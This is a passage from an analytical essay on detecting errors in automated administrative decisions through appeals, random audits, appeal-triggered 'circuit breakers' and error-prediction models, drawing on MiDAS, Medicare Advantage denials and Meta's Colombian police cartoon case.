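Huq's example of MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud, strongly supports his argument. Between 2013 and 2015, MiDAS flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent without human involvement, and about 85% of the flags were false. An auditor who drew 100 of those flags at random would have found about 85 false ones, so nobody needed to wait for appeals to discover a failure on that scale. Huq adds that people working with MiDAS still made false accusations about 44% of the time, so human involvement alone would not have fixed it.

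Audits, however, can miss errors that appeals reveal, which matters a great deal for referral. An auditor who reads only the agency's file would miss the stale wage records in type T, just as the system does, whereas the appellant has the payslip. Similarly, in Genn and Thomas's experiment, panels that read only the original papers allowed the appeal far less often than panels that also watched the hearing.

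An audit can avoid this problem if the auditor contacts the applicant, though each review then costs more. Auditors can also learn from appeals to ask questions they would not have thought of. Once a few appellants have produced recent payslips, an auditor knows to request them in similar cases. Huq is right that appeals are a poor way to measure how often a system errs, but they are a good source of facts about why it does.

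### Appeals against US health insurers

Medicare Advantage illustrates these problems. Medicare is the US public health programme for older and disabled people, and Medicare Advantage is the part that private insurers run. These insurers often require prior authorization, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it.

According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they appealed. For every 100 denials, about nine therefore ended in a successful appeal (11.5% × 80.7% = 9.3%), and more than 88 were not appealed.

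Insurers insisted that human reviewers had to make every final denial, according to a letter to UnitedHealthcare from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). But the subcommittee's inquiry found signs that staff may have been under pressure to follow predictive software's recommendations. The figures therefore can't show how often a machine errs, but they do show how little we can learn from appeal statistics about decisions that nobody appealed.

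In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which includes figures for skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. The sample consists of requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. These insurers cover 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for post-acute and long-term care medicine. They denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

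HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and that the rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". That concern is reasonable, but the figures don't show how many denials were wrong. Out of 100 denials, people appealed 18 and won about 17 times. Even if all 17 of those denials were wrong, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, to 99%, if all of them were.

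A companion report covers two more expensive kinds of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) combines the three sets of figures. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Overturned, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
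| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The reversal rate on appeal is more than twice as high for skilled nursing denials as for the other two types, but the share of all denials that are overturned is fairly similar across the three. People may appeal more readily when more money is at stake, and the average stay costs traditional Medicare $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, compared with $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility. If so, appeals about long-term care hospitals probably include a larger share of weak cases, which would lower their success rate even if the insurers' first decisions were no better.

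One service can have a higher success rate on appeal than another but a smaller share of all its denials reversed. According to KFF's figures for 2022, people in traditional, government-run Medicare appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. Appeals therefore reversed about 5% of all the ambulance denials, compared with about 1% of the equipment denials.

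### The insurers' reply and what would settle it

According to *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that HHS OIG had given no reasons for the denials. It argues that the data do not separate denials on medical grounds from administrative ones, such as those for missing documents or providers outside the insurer's network. AHIP says that insurers often overturn a denial because the provider's office sends information that the first request lacked. It also objects that the figures predate the industry's June 2025 promises to simplify prior authorization.

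The first part of this reply is reasonable, because a denial can be correct based on the file and still be overturned once a missing document arrives. But AHIP's statement, as Connole reports it, gives no figure for how often that happens. If missing documents do explain most of the reversals, someone could ask for them before the denial takes effect. That would spare patients a delay that averages five to six days, according to KFF. Connole also quotes Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher, who suggests that insurers should have to explain each reversal so that regulators can tell an inappropriate denial from a billing error or a change in the patient's condition.

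KFF offers another explanation. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there lowers the insurer's public quality rating. When few people appeal, the insurer may find it easier to grant every appeal. According to the senators' letter, UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of appealed denials for skilled nursing. When a reviewer reverses nearly every appealed denial, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are both close to 1, and the formula reduces to the chance that somebody appeals. An error predictor trained on those reversals would learn to recognise who appeals but not which denials were wrong.

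Only checking the denials themselves can answer the question. The senators' letter cites a 2022 HHS OIG review of individual cases, in which 13% of prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Over the same years, insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials. Both figures can be true. They measure different things, since a reversal may rest on documents that were missing at first. The benefits agency also has a low error rate and a high reversal rate.

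HHS OIG is now running a similar check on post-acute care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations' Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024) describes a review of medical records for a sample of cases to find how many denied requests met the coverage rules. The office expects to complete the series in fiscal year 2028.

Regulators can also spot some warning signs without any appeals, by comparing denial rates between groups. The insurers denied 40% of skilled nursing requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of all other requests. Yaver points out that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. The gap doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, because the two groups may have different medical needs, but it shows regulators which denials to check.

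### Learning from reversals when most cases have no label

The benefits agency could try to correct its data statistically. It has 1,780 reversed refusals and 98,220 others, and treating all the others as correct would mislabel 8,400 wrong refusals. Positive-unlabelled learning, a family of machine-learning methods, instead treats the reversed refusals as known errors and the rest as unknown.

In the simplest form of the method, the agency trains a model to estimate the chance that a refusal will be reversed. If reviewers never reverse a correct refusal, that chance equals *e* × *c*, where *e* is the error rate and *c* = *a*₁·*r*₁ is the chance that a wrong refusal is appealed and reversed (16% in the example). The agency then divides the model's estimate by *c* to get the estimated error rate.

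This works if *c* is the same for all cases. The agency can then rank cases correctly without knowing *c*, and the ranking is enough to choose which ones to refer. But in the two-group example, *c* is 24% for group A and 8% for group B. Dividing by the average of 16% gives estimated error rates of 15% and 5%, when both are really 10%. The method no longer assumes that cases without an appeal are correct, but it still favours the group that appeals more.

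Mistaken reversals cause a smaller problem. In the example, 180 of the 1,780 "known errors" were in fact correct refusals. A blind second review of the reversed cases could remove many of these mistakes from the set.

### Weighting by the probability of appeal

A common way to correct for unrepresentative data is to give more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented. The agency would estimate each person's chance of appealing from recorded facts, such as language, age and whether an adviser helped with the claim. It would then train the error predictor on the appealed cases alone, weighting each by one divided by that chance. An appeal from someone with a 2% chance of appealing would count five times as much as one from someone with a 10% chance.

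Weighting assumes that, among people with the same recorded facts, those who appeal are no more likely to have been wrongly refused than those who don't. Shavell's argument implies that they are more likely. In the two-group example, 4.8% of people in group A and 2.8% in group B appeal. Weighting by these figures gives estimated error rates of 54% and 35%, the same as the reversal rates. Weighting corrects for differences in recorded facts between people who appeal and people who don't, but not for what they know about their own cases.

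The agency would need to know the chance of appeal for wrong refusals in particular. With that, it could rearrange the formula:

*e* = (P(reversal | *x*) − *a*₀·*r*₀) / (*a*₁·*r*₁ − *a*₀·*r*₀)

For group A this gives (2.58% − 0.2%) / (24% − 0.2%) = 10%, and for group B (0.98% − 0.2%) / (8% − 0.2%) = 10%. Both answers are right. But the agency can't calculate *a*₁ without knowing how many wrong refusals went unappealed, and it can't learn that from any amount of data on appeals.

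Weighting also fails where nobody appeals, since there is nothing to weight. Keswani and colleagues address a similar difficulty in lending. Their method uses the trained model only for kinds of applicants whose outcomes the lender has seen often enough, and reweights the past data to match the population. It approves some of the remaining applicants to learn whether they repay, while limiting the expected share of bad loans. On two standard datasets, about income and credit, the model approved a larger share of good applicants in every group, though overall performance fell slightly. The benefits agency could explore more cheaply than a bank, because it can have a person check a refusal without first paying the claim.

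### Random audit

To find out about the refusals that nobody appealed, the agency has to review some of them. The 3,800 appeals leave 96,200 unappealed refusals, of which 8,000 are wrong. If the agency thoroughly reviews a random sample of 2,000, it should find about 166 errors, or 8.3%. Allowing for chance, it could conclude that roughly 6,800 to 9,200 of the unappealed refusals are wrong. It could then estimate *a*₁ and use the corrected formula.

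An audit split evenly between the two groups would find about 74 errors in group A and 93 in group B. That difference could be due to chance, so the agency couldn't be sure that B has more hidden errors. But it would have ample evidence against the naive model's estimate that refusals in A are 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as those in B.

The figure of 166 depends on auditors recognising every error and never marking a correct refusal as wrong. If they were only as accurate as the appeal reviewers, who recognise 80% of errors and wrongly mark 10% of correct refusals, they would mark about 316 of the 2,000 refusals as wrong, and only 133 of those would be real errors. The agency can correct the total if it knows how accurate its auditors are. Since 316 is 15.8% of 2,000, the corrected error rate is (15.8% − 10%) / (80% − 10%), or 8.3%, which is 166 refusals. The correction doesn't show which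 of the 316 are real errors, so the agency would need a second opinion on them before using them to train a model.

Audits are also slow to find rare problems. Suppose that one type of case makes up 1% of refusals, and that 30% of those refusals are wrong. The audit would include about 19 of them and find five errors, while appeals would produce about 49 reversals of the same type in the same year. So it makes sense to draw extra audit cases from the types that appeals identify and from groups that seldom appeal. The agency can weight these cases safely because it set their chances of selection itself. It should also continue to audit a smaller random sample of everything else, including after referral starts, when the referred cases will produce fewer appeals.

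The hardest part of an audit may be getting replies from people who did not appeal. If auditors need a payslip to recognise an error, they have to write to these people, and some will ignore this letter too. Those who don't reply may be the same people who couldn't cope with an appeal, in which case the audit would miss the errors it was meant to find. Where the law allows it, an auditor could ask the employer for the wage record instead.

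## Pausing automation when similar cases keep being reversed

If reviewers keep reversing decisions in one group of similar cases, an agency can stop automating that group while it finds out why, without waiting for an audit. The agency sorts its decisions into groups, counts the appeals and reversals in each, and pauses automated action on a group once the counts reach a set threshold, so it doesn't need an error predictor. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its version an "appeals circuit breaker".

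At the benefits agency, a pause would delay refusals in the group until a person has checked them. On a social network, posts usually stay visible while they await review, so a mistaken pause can leave harmful material online.

### How far one reversal carries over

Broad groups collect appeals faster than narrow ones, but their cases have less in common.

| Cases grouped by | Example | What a reversal implies for the others |
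|---|---|---|
| Identical content | Copies of one image | The same result for every copy, unless the caption or setting decided the appeal |
| Near-duplicates | The same image, rotated or with a watermark | The same result for most, unless the edit changes the meaning |
| Rule applied | Refusals that counted a tax refund as income | The same result for all if the rule was wrong; nothing if only a fact about one person was wrong |
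| Similar features | Refusals of people who recently changed jobs | A higher chance of error, but each case needs its own check |

Platforms find copies by hashing. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US advocacy group, software usually converts an image into a string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of other uploads. Perceptual hashing still finds a match after small changes, such as a watermark or a rotation, but usually not after someone has put text over the image. It also ignores context, so it treats a photograph of an attack the same way whether a journalist posts it to report the attack or a supporter posts it to celebrate.

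Even when images are identical, then, a reversal for one applies to the others only if the reviewer's reason concerned the image itself. A similar limit already applies to rulings by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. According to its *Colombian police cartoon* decision (2022), Meta must assess whether it can apply each ruling to "identical content with parallel context".

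An organisation can also group cases by the tool that handled them. The Center for Democracy & Technology notes that Meta reported restoring more than 413,000 items in early 2022 after a bug in its matching software had flagged them by mistake. If the bug affected many different images, the number of reversals for each image could have stayed low while the total for the software jumped.

Groups based on features are the least reliable, because someone has to guess which features matter. In the agency's type T, stale wage records cause the errors. A group of everyone who recently changed jobs would include people whose records are current. It would also miss people whose records are stale for another reason, such as an employer who reports wages late.

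### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a comment with a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Facebook removed it 16 months later, after a reviewer mistakenly added the image to one of Meta's Media Matching Service banks for criminal organisations. These banks store hashes of images that people have already judged, so that software can act on further copies. Some banks also scan old posts, which may explain why Facebook removed such an old comment with only three views.

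The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal, this time under its policy on incitement to violence instead of the one on dangerous organisations. Altogether, users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of the appeals (98%). The user who took the case to the Oversight Board was presumably one of the five who lost. The cartoon stayed in the bank despite the 210 reversals.

Meta already required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter this kind of bank, and it had a system to detect banked images with many successful appeals. That system alerted Meta's engineers to the cartoon around the time of the removal. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta still hadn't reviewed the image or taken it out of the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing the image about the alert.

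The counting worked, but nobody acted on it. This is the main reason to prefer a pause to an alert. After an alert, the software keeps removing posts until somebody responds, whereas a pause stops the removals until then. With a pause, the cartoon would have stayed online even if nobody had responded.

A pause alone would not have been enough, however. A bank that scans old posts can remove many copies before anyone has time to appeal, so the organisation must also reopen its earlier decisions. Meta did this once the Board had selected the case, restoring the remaining copies and cancelling the penalties on users' accounts. It did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals, arguing that the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the affected users appealed.

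The Board made three recommendations:

- Meta should reassess banked content that has high rates of appeal and of successful appeal. It should tell the Board which rates trigger a review, and confirm publicly that this happens for every bank of violating content.
- It should limit the time between marking an image for another review and removing it from the bank, and give the Board data on its progress over the next year.
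- It should publish error rates for content it has banked by mistake, broken down by content policy.

### Meta's response

In its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in June 2023, Meta agreed to carry out the first two recommendations in part. It wrote that most banks had automated alerts for anomalies or spikes in appeals. Staff review the images that triggered an alert, remove any that don't belong in the bank, and put harmless ones in an "ignore" bank so that the software doesn't act on future copies. For some established banks, teams pull out content with a high appeal rate within 48 hours for a possible new review.

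Meta also expected more of its teams to adopt the appeals circuit breaker, which pauses a cluster of content after "a small number of successful appeals" if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is "reasonable". The page does not specify the number or the ratio.

"Ignore" banks are a quick remedy, but they can spread mistakes just as removal banks can. If a reviewer wrongly clears an image that breaks the rules, the software will leave every copy up. Adding an image to an "ignore" bank should therefore require at least as many reviewers as adding one to a removal bank.

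Meta rejected the third recommendation, arguing that error rates for individual banks could confuse people because a later step in the process may correct an earlier mistake. But the Board had asked for error rates by policy, not by bank. The argument also doesn't fit the cartoon case well, because the later step there was the appeal, which helped only people who appealed and won.

Progress on the other two recommendations was gradual. In February 2023, Meta (2023) reported that some teams had begun small tests, and that time limits for reviews would probably continue to differ between banks. Three months later, Meta (2023) reported that spike detection was running for certain types of violation. Some teams were searching overturned appeals by hand for wrongly banked images, a search the company hoped to automate that year. Some teams also required three reviewers to agree before banking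 an image.

In November 2023, Meta (2023) declared the first recommendation complete after setting up a working group to standardise its banks. Meta did not publish the trigger rates in the update, although it may have given them to the Board privately. It also did not confirm that reviews now happen for every bank, as the Board had asked. Meta still planned to set an upper time limit where feasible, but did not expect to report more until the third quarter of 2024. Its 2023 updates on these recommendations do not show how often the circuit breaker has paused anything or how often the pause was justified.

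### Setting a trigger from small counts

The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) repeats that such a high reversal rate should have led to a review. But a trigger should require far fewer than 215 appeals.

Suppose that *s* out of *n* appeals in a group have succeeded. A simple way to estimate the underlying success rate is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the first appeal. The estimate is then

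(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Three reversals in four appeals give an estimated rate of 4/6, or 67%, rather than the raw 75%. For the cartoon, 210 reversals in 215 appeals give 211/217, or 97%. The estimates differ much more in precision than in size. There is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 28% and 95% in the first case, and between about 95% and 99% for the cartoon.

A trigger can take this uncertainty into account. For example, an organisation might pause a group once it is at least 95% sure that more than half of such appeals would succeed. With the uniform prior, this requires:

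| Appeals lost so far | Successful appeals needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 |

Three reversals in four appeals would not reach the trigger, because they give only 81% certainty. The cartoon would probably have reached it on the fourth appeal, because at a success rate of 98%, the chance that the first four appeals all succeed is about 91%.

This trigger is too sensitive for an organisation where many appeals succeed anyway. In the agency's worked example, reviewers reverse 47% of appealed refusals. At that rate, the first four appeals would all succeed by chance in about 5% of ordinary groups. If the agency monitored 1,000 such groups, it would pause about 50 of them unnecessarily.

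One solution is to start from the agency's usual reversal rate of 47% instead of a uniform prior. If the agency gives that rate the weight of ten past appeals, the estimate becomes (*s* + 4.7) / (*n* + 10). Three reversals in four appeals give only 55%, while the cartoon's figures still give 95%. A group's estimate stays close to the average when it has few appeals and depends almost entirely on its own record when it has many.

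When nearly all appeals succeed, the success rate is useless as a trigger for pausing automation. US insurers overturned 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities. At that rate, the first four appeals would all succeed in about four in five groups of similar cases. A regulator would do better to look for groups in which successful appeals make up an unusually large share of all denials.

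The right trigger also depends on how much harm a mistaken pause would do. The agency would lose only some reviewers' time, so it could reasonably act on three reversals in four appeals. A platform could not take the same risk with images of child abuse. It should review the image urgently but keep blocking copies until the review is finished. For other content, the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that a match should lead to automatic removal only if the material breaks the rules in every context, and that a moderator should judge all other matches. That would prevent many errors without anyone having to appeal, but a person would have to look at each of those other matches.

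### Identical cases and similar cases

When the cases are copies of one image and context doesn't matter, they all have the same right answer, and each appeal is another attempt to find it. Suppose that 10% of banked images were banked by mistake, and that reviewers reverse 80% of wrong removals and 10% of right ones. Each reversal then multiplies the odds that the image was banked by mistake by eight (80% / 10%), and each lost appeal multiplies them by about 0.22 (20% / 90%).

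The chance that the image is harmless rises from 10% to 47% after one reversal and to 88% after two. After three reversals and one failed appeal, it is 93%. The same probability applies to the next copy, whoever posts it. The people who appeal are a biased sample, but this makes little difference because they all posted the same image. The calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently.

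Cases that are similar but not identical can have different right answers. At the appeal and success rates in the earlier example, the agency would receive 740 appeals from type T in a year and reverse 494 of the refusals. This 67% success rate matches the estimate from three reversals in four appeals, but is much more precise. Further appeals would make the figure more precise but would not bring it closer to T's error rate of 30%.

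Enough reversals of decisions about one image therefore justify removing it from the bank, but reversals in T justify only having a person check each new refusal.

Even so, one month of appeals would be enough for T to stand out. It would produce about 62 appeals and 41 reversals a month, while at the agency's usual rate 62 appeals would produce about 29 reversals. A gap that large would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. The main delay would be waiting for reviewers to rule, which may take months. A sudden rise in appeals is weaker evidence than a run of reversals, but it arrives sooner. In its May 2023 update, Meta described plans to respond to such spikes by sampling the affected cases for urgent human review. The agency could do the same and pause automation only for confirmed reversals.

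### Appeals meant to trip the trigger

People who know about a trigger may try to set it off. Suppose a group uses 50 accounts to post the same banned recruitment video and appeals every removal. If reviewers wrongly reverse 10% of correct removals, about five appeals will succeed. A trigger that required only three reversals would pause enforcement 89% of the time. Under the rule in the table above, the chance of a pause is about one in 10,000, because the lost appeals count against the group. This is a good reason for Meta's circuit breaker to use the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals as well as the number of successes.

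A ratio can also mislead, because many unfounded appeals can hide a real problem. Suppose 60 people in T whom the agency had correctly refused appealed using a template they found online, and six of them won. The month's figures would change from 41 reversals in 62 appeals to 47 in 122, and the success rate would fall from 66% to 39%, even if nobody intended to lower it. The agency can guard against this by also checking whether the number of reversals is unusually high for the size of the group.

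The most important defence is to have a person review the case again before the organisation releases anything. Applicants who successfully attacked the agency's trigger would then get only a human check, which they could fail. On a platform, the attackers' video would be online for some time while it awaited review. The review therefore needs a short deadline, and the most dangerous material should stay blocked until the review is finished.

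Counting only one appeal from each account towards the trigger also helps, as does giving less weight to accounts created just before the appeals began. The organisation should apply the limit to the people affected, not to whoever submits the forms, because an advice centre may file 50 sound appeals for 50 clients. Coordination doesn't prove bad faith either, since Colombian protesters would have been right if they had organised a campaign of appeals over the cartoon.

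Finally, the organisation can keep the exact threshold secret from the public but disclose it to an overseer. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that disclosure need not be all or nothing, since different audiences use information for different purposes. They also warn that organisations can use the fear of gaming as an excuse to hide their own failings, so nobody should accept that reason for secrecy without checking it. The Board's first recommendation similarly asked Meta to give the trigger rates to the Board but to confirm publicly only that the reviews were taking place.

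Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations can disclose error rates without helping anyone to game the system. An attacker who knew how many images a bank contains by mistake would still not know how many appeals it takes to pause automation. An overseer who knew both the threshold and the appeal counts could have asked Meta why 210 reversals had not removed the cartoon from its bank, without waiting for a user to bring the case.

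## Models that predict which decisions are wrong

An appeals circuit breaker pauses every case in a predefined group. An agency can be more selective by scoring each provisional refusal on how likely it is to be wrong and having a person check those with the highest scores. There are four main ways to produce these scores.

| Method | Inputs | Training target | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
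| The deciding system's own confidence | The data the system already uses | The original task, with no extra training | The estimated chance that the decision is right | Errors that the system makes with high confidence |
| Error predictor | The same data, plus the decision and the confidence | Errors that reviewers found on appeal or in audits | The estimated chance that the decision is wrong | Learning who appeals instead of whose refusal was wrong |
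| Outlier model | The facts of the case, without the decision-maker's identity | What people decided in past cases | The estimated share of decision-makers who would disagree | Mistakes that most decision-makers share |
| Defect check | The text of the decision and the case records | Rules that experts write, or past decisions in which experts have marked a defect | A named flag, such as "cites the wrong age rule" | Defects that nobody has listed |

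### Confidence and abstention

Many automated systems calculate a probability before they decide. If the benefits system puts the chance that an applicant does not qualify at 70%, it refuses the application with 70% confidence. The agency can have a person decide whenever the confidence is below a threshold. Researchers call this abstention, and the idea goes back to the 1970s.

Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, set out the usual definitions. Let *v*(*x*) be the system's confidence in its decision on case *x*, and τ the threshold. Then:

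- the system decides the case if *v*(*x*) ≥ τ, and otherwise abstains
- coverage is the share of cases that the system still decides
- selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

An organisation often chooses the coverage first. If it wants people to decide 10% of cases, it computes the confidence for past cases that it kept out of training, and sets τ so that 10% of them have a confidence below τ. The agency would then refer 10,000 of its 100,000 refusals. If these were exactly the refusals of type T, the selective risk would fall from 10% to 7.8% (7,000 errors in 90,000 decisions).

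Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 70% of the refusals with 70% confidence are correct. To be useful for referral, confidence must also be lower for refusals that are more likely to be wrong. A system that gave every refusal a confidence of 90% would be perfectly calibrated, because 90,000 of the 100,000 refusals are right, but the agency couldn't use it to choose which refusals to refer. A system that gave 70% to type T and 92% to everything else would be calibrated and useful.

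The system would probably make type T refusals with high confidence, because the outdated wage record shows a full salary and the case looks easy. If earlier refusals of the same kind went into the training data as correct, the system has learned to refuse such people with near certainty. Low confidence identifies close calls, such as an applicant whose hours vary from month to month, and a person reading the same file may find those just as hard.

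Recalibration would not fix this. Engineers usually rescale all the scores with a single formula, which changes the percentages but not the order of the cases, so the same tenth would fall below the threshold. They could rescale the scores for type T separately, but first they would need to know how often its refusals are wrong.

The agency could measure a language model's confidence by the probability it assigns to the word "refuse", a percentage it writes on request, or how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Each measure needs testing against audited cases. Consistency can be especially misleading. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek answered one refund request the same way every time, but gave the opposite answer once the recorded outcomes of past cases changed. Judged by consistency, it would have appeared completely confident in both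 answers.

Lenders and colleagues cite earlier work showing that abstention can raise overall accuracy while making results worse for some demographic groups. Their method, IFAC, therefore refers some confident decisions to people, as well as uncertain ones. It first searches past cases for rules that link a sensitive trait to a result. In their hypothetical example, a model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but for 40% of other people with one. When a new case matches such a rule, IFAC compares how similar people inside and outside a favoured group fared. If the gap is large and the system is confident, IFAC sends the case to a person, together with the rule and the comparison.

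This is a useful addition because it can catch errors made with high confidence and shows the reviewer why the case was referred. The agency could run the same search on non-sensitive traits, such as a recent change of job. However, IFAC reverses a prediction without human review if it looks both unfair and uncertain, on the grounds that it was probably wrong. A benefits agency would do better to send those cases to a person too.

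### How to train an error predictor

The agency could train an error predictor as follows.

1. Rebuild each past refusal as it stood at the moment of decision. The inputs are the facts as the system read them, the version of the system, its decision and its confidence. Anything that came later stays out, including the corrected wage record, the appeal letter, the reviewer's notes and the fact that the person appealed.
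2. Label the refusals that somebody has examined. Leave out concessions and reversals that resulted from a change of policy, and treat refusals that nobody has examined as unknown.
3. Correct the labels for differences in who appeals, using the random audit.
4. Choose a cut-off date, such as 1 January, and train only on refusals whose review had finished by then.
5. Use audited refusals from January to March to choose the model's settings and calibrate its estimates.
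6. Test the finished model once, on audited refusals from April to June.
7. Run it in the background for a few months without referring anything, and compare its scores with what new audits find.

The agency needs to treat lost appeals carefully in the second step. In the earlier example, 2,020 of the 3,800 appeals fail, and 400 of those concern refusals that were wrong. If the agency labelled every lost appeal as a correct refusal, about a fifth of those labels would be mistaken. It could get a second opinion on lost appeals or give them less weight.

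The cut-off date prevents the agency from testing the model on near-copies of errors in its training data. Suppose a faulty data feed causes hundreds of nearly identical errors in March. If the agency split its cases at random, some of these errors would be used for training and others for testing, and the model would seem good at finding new errors. The review date matters as well as the refusal date, because a model trained in January could not have used a May ruling on a December refusal.

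### Predicting appeals in Brazilian courts

De Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022) followed both precautions in *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals*. They trained three models to predict whether a panel of judges would reverse a ruling by a Brazilian federal small claims court. About two-thirds of the cases these courts hear concern social security or social assistance. The models' only input was the text of the first ruling, which the losing side has before deciding whether to appeal.

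They sorted 765,602 appeals by the date of the panel's ruling and trained the models on the earliest 80%, up to March 2018. They argue that a random split would have inflated the results because law and judicial habits change, which makes similar cases more likely to end the same way if judges decide them around the same time. Their own test may still slightly overstate the models' performance, because they divided the last 20% at random between tuning and testing, so both sets cover the same two years.

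The panels upheld 79% of the rulings, and a model that always predicted "upheld" would be right 79% of the time without finding a single reversal. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction:

MCC = (*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Here *TP* counts the reversals the model predicted, *FN* the reversals it missed, *FP* the upheld rulings it wrongly marked as reversals, and *TN* the upheld rulings it correctly marked as upheld.

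The best model scored 0.37. A group of 22 judges and court clerks, who predicted the outcomes of 690 of the test cases, scored 0.13. If a panel reverses 210 of 1,000 rulings and someone picks 210 as likely reversals, a score of 0.37 corresponds to about 105 correct picks and 0.13 to about 65, while random picks would include about 44 reversals.

The model did much better than the experts, but about half the decisions it flagged as wrong in this illustration would actually be correct. That error rate would be unacceptable in a system that decided appeals, but it is quite good for referral, where a mistaken flag leads only to one unnecessary review.

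The agency could not use the same training labels, though, because the Brazilian government often appeals when it loses, so some of the reversals in the data took a benefit away. To find wrong refusals, the agency would have to train the model on appeals by applicants. It also has much less data, with 1,780 reversals a year compared with more than 160,000 full or partial reversals in the Brazilian dataset.

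### Predicting appeals against health insurers

Gartner (2025), in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, built a similar predictor for external appeals in US health insurance, in which an independent reviewer examines an insurer's denial. The input is a short description of the case, with the type of insurance and the state if known. The model predicts whether the reviewer will uphold the denial or overturn it at least in part, unless it classifies the description as having too little information to predict the outcome.

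Some descriptions are very informative. In California's state-regulated commercial plans, for example, reviewers overturn more than 80% of appealed denials of Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug. Other descriptions, such as "My hospital stay was denied", could describe either a good or a bad decision.

The data came from 73,987 case descriptions in databases run by New York and California regulators. Many of these include the outcome that the model is meant to predict. One starts with a request for a drug for a 17-month-old boy and ends with the reviewer's finding that the plan's denial should be overturned. A model trained on the whole text could simply learn to recognise such endings.

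To prevent this, Gartner took 1,000 descriptions and marked the passages that a patient could have written before appealing. He then trained a second model to find such passages in the rest. In a test, about 92% of the text it selected was of this kind. The other 8% may contain hints about the outcome, which would make the main model's scores somewhat too high. Gartner also split the cases at random instead of by date, so the scores don't measure how well the model would predict next year's appeals.

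The most accurate model, ClinicalBERT, was right in 74.0% of 9,745 test cases, compared with 53.1% for always guessing "upheld". GPT-4o-mini, with two worked examples in its prompt, was right in 53.2%. It is a small model from 2024, so its result is weak evidence about current language models. ClinicalBERT's area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of ranking, was 0.889, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

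Gartner warns against treating a predicted outcome as the outcome a patient deserves. Historical decisions encode biases that he could not sufficiently account for, and the data contain little information about race or income. Most of the cases concern people over 50 with commercial insurance, and all reached an external reviewer. He advises against using the data to fully automate the review of denials, but suggests that regulators could require faster review where the model predicts a reversal.

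That use is safer because a person still decides, but the bias would affect who gets a faster review. If reviewers have wrongly rejected appeals from one group of patients for years, the predictor will rate that group's denials as correct and move them down the queue.

### Decisions that most judges would reject

An agency with few reversals could instead compare its decisions with what people decided in similar cases. Laqueur and Copus propose doing this for courts by training a model on a court's past decisions and using it to choose which new decisions should get a second look.

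In an asylum court, the model would predict the chance of a grant from the facts of the case. It would leave out influences that shouldn't matter, such as which judge heard the case, the time of day, and whether the judge's football team had won the night before. The prediction averages over these influences, so Laqueur and Copus interpret it as the share of judges who would grant asylum. If a grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, then:

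degree of error = |decision − prediction|

If the predicted probability of a grant is 0.95, a grant has a degree of error of 0.05 and a refusal has 0.95. The court would review the decisions with the highest degree of error first. It could also set a threshold to match the legal standard, for example reviewing decisions with a degree of error above 0.5 where appeal judges decide afresh, and above 0.8 where they correct only clear errors. A prediction near 0.5 means that judges disagree, and reviewing those cases may do more to develop the law than to correct mistakes.

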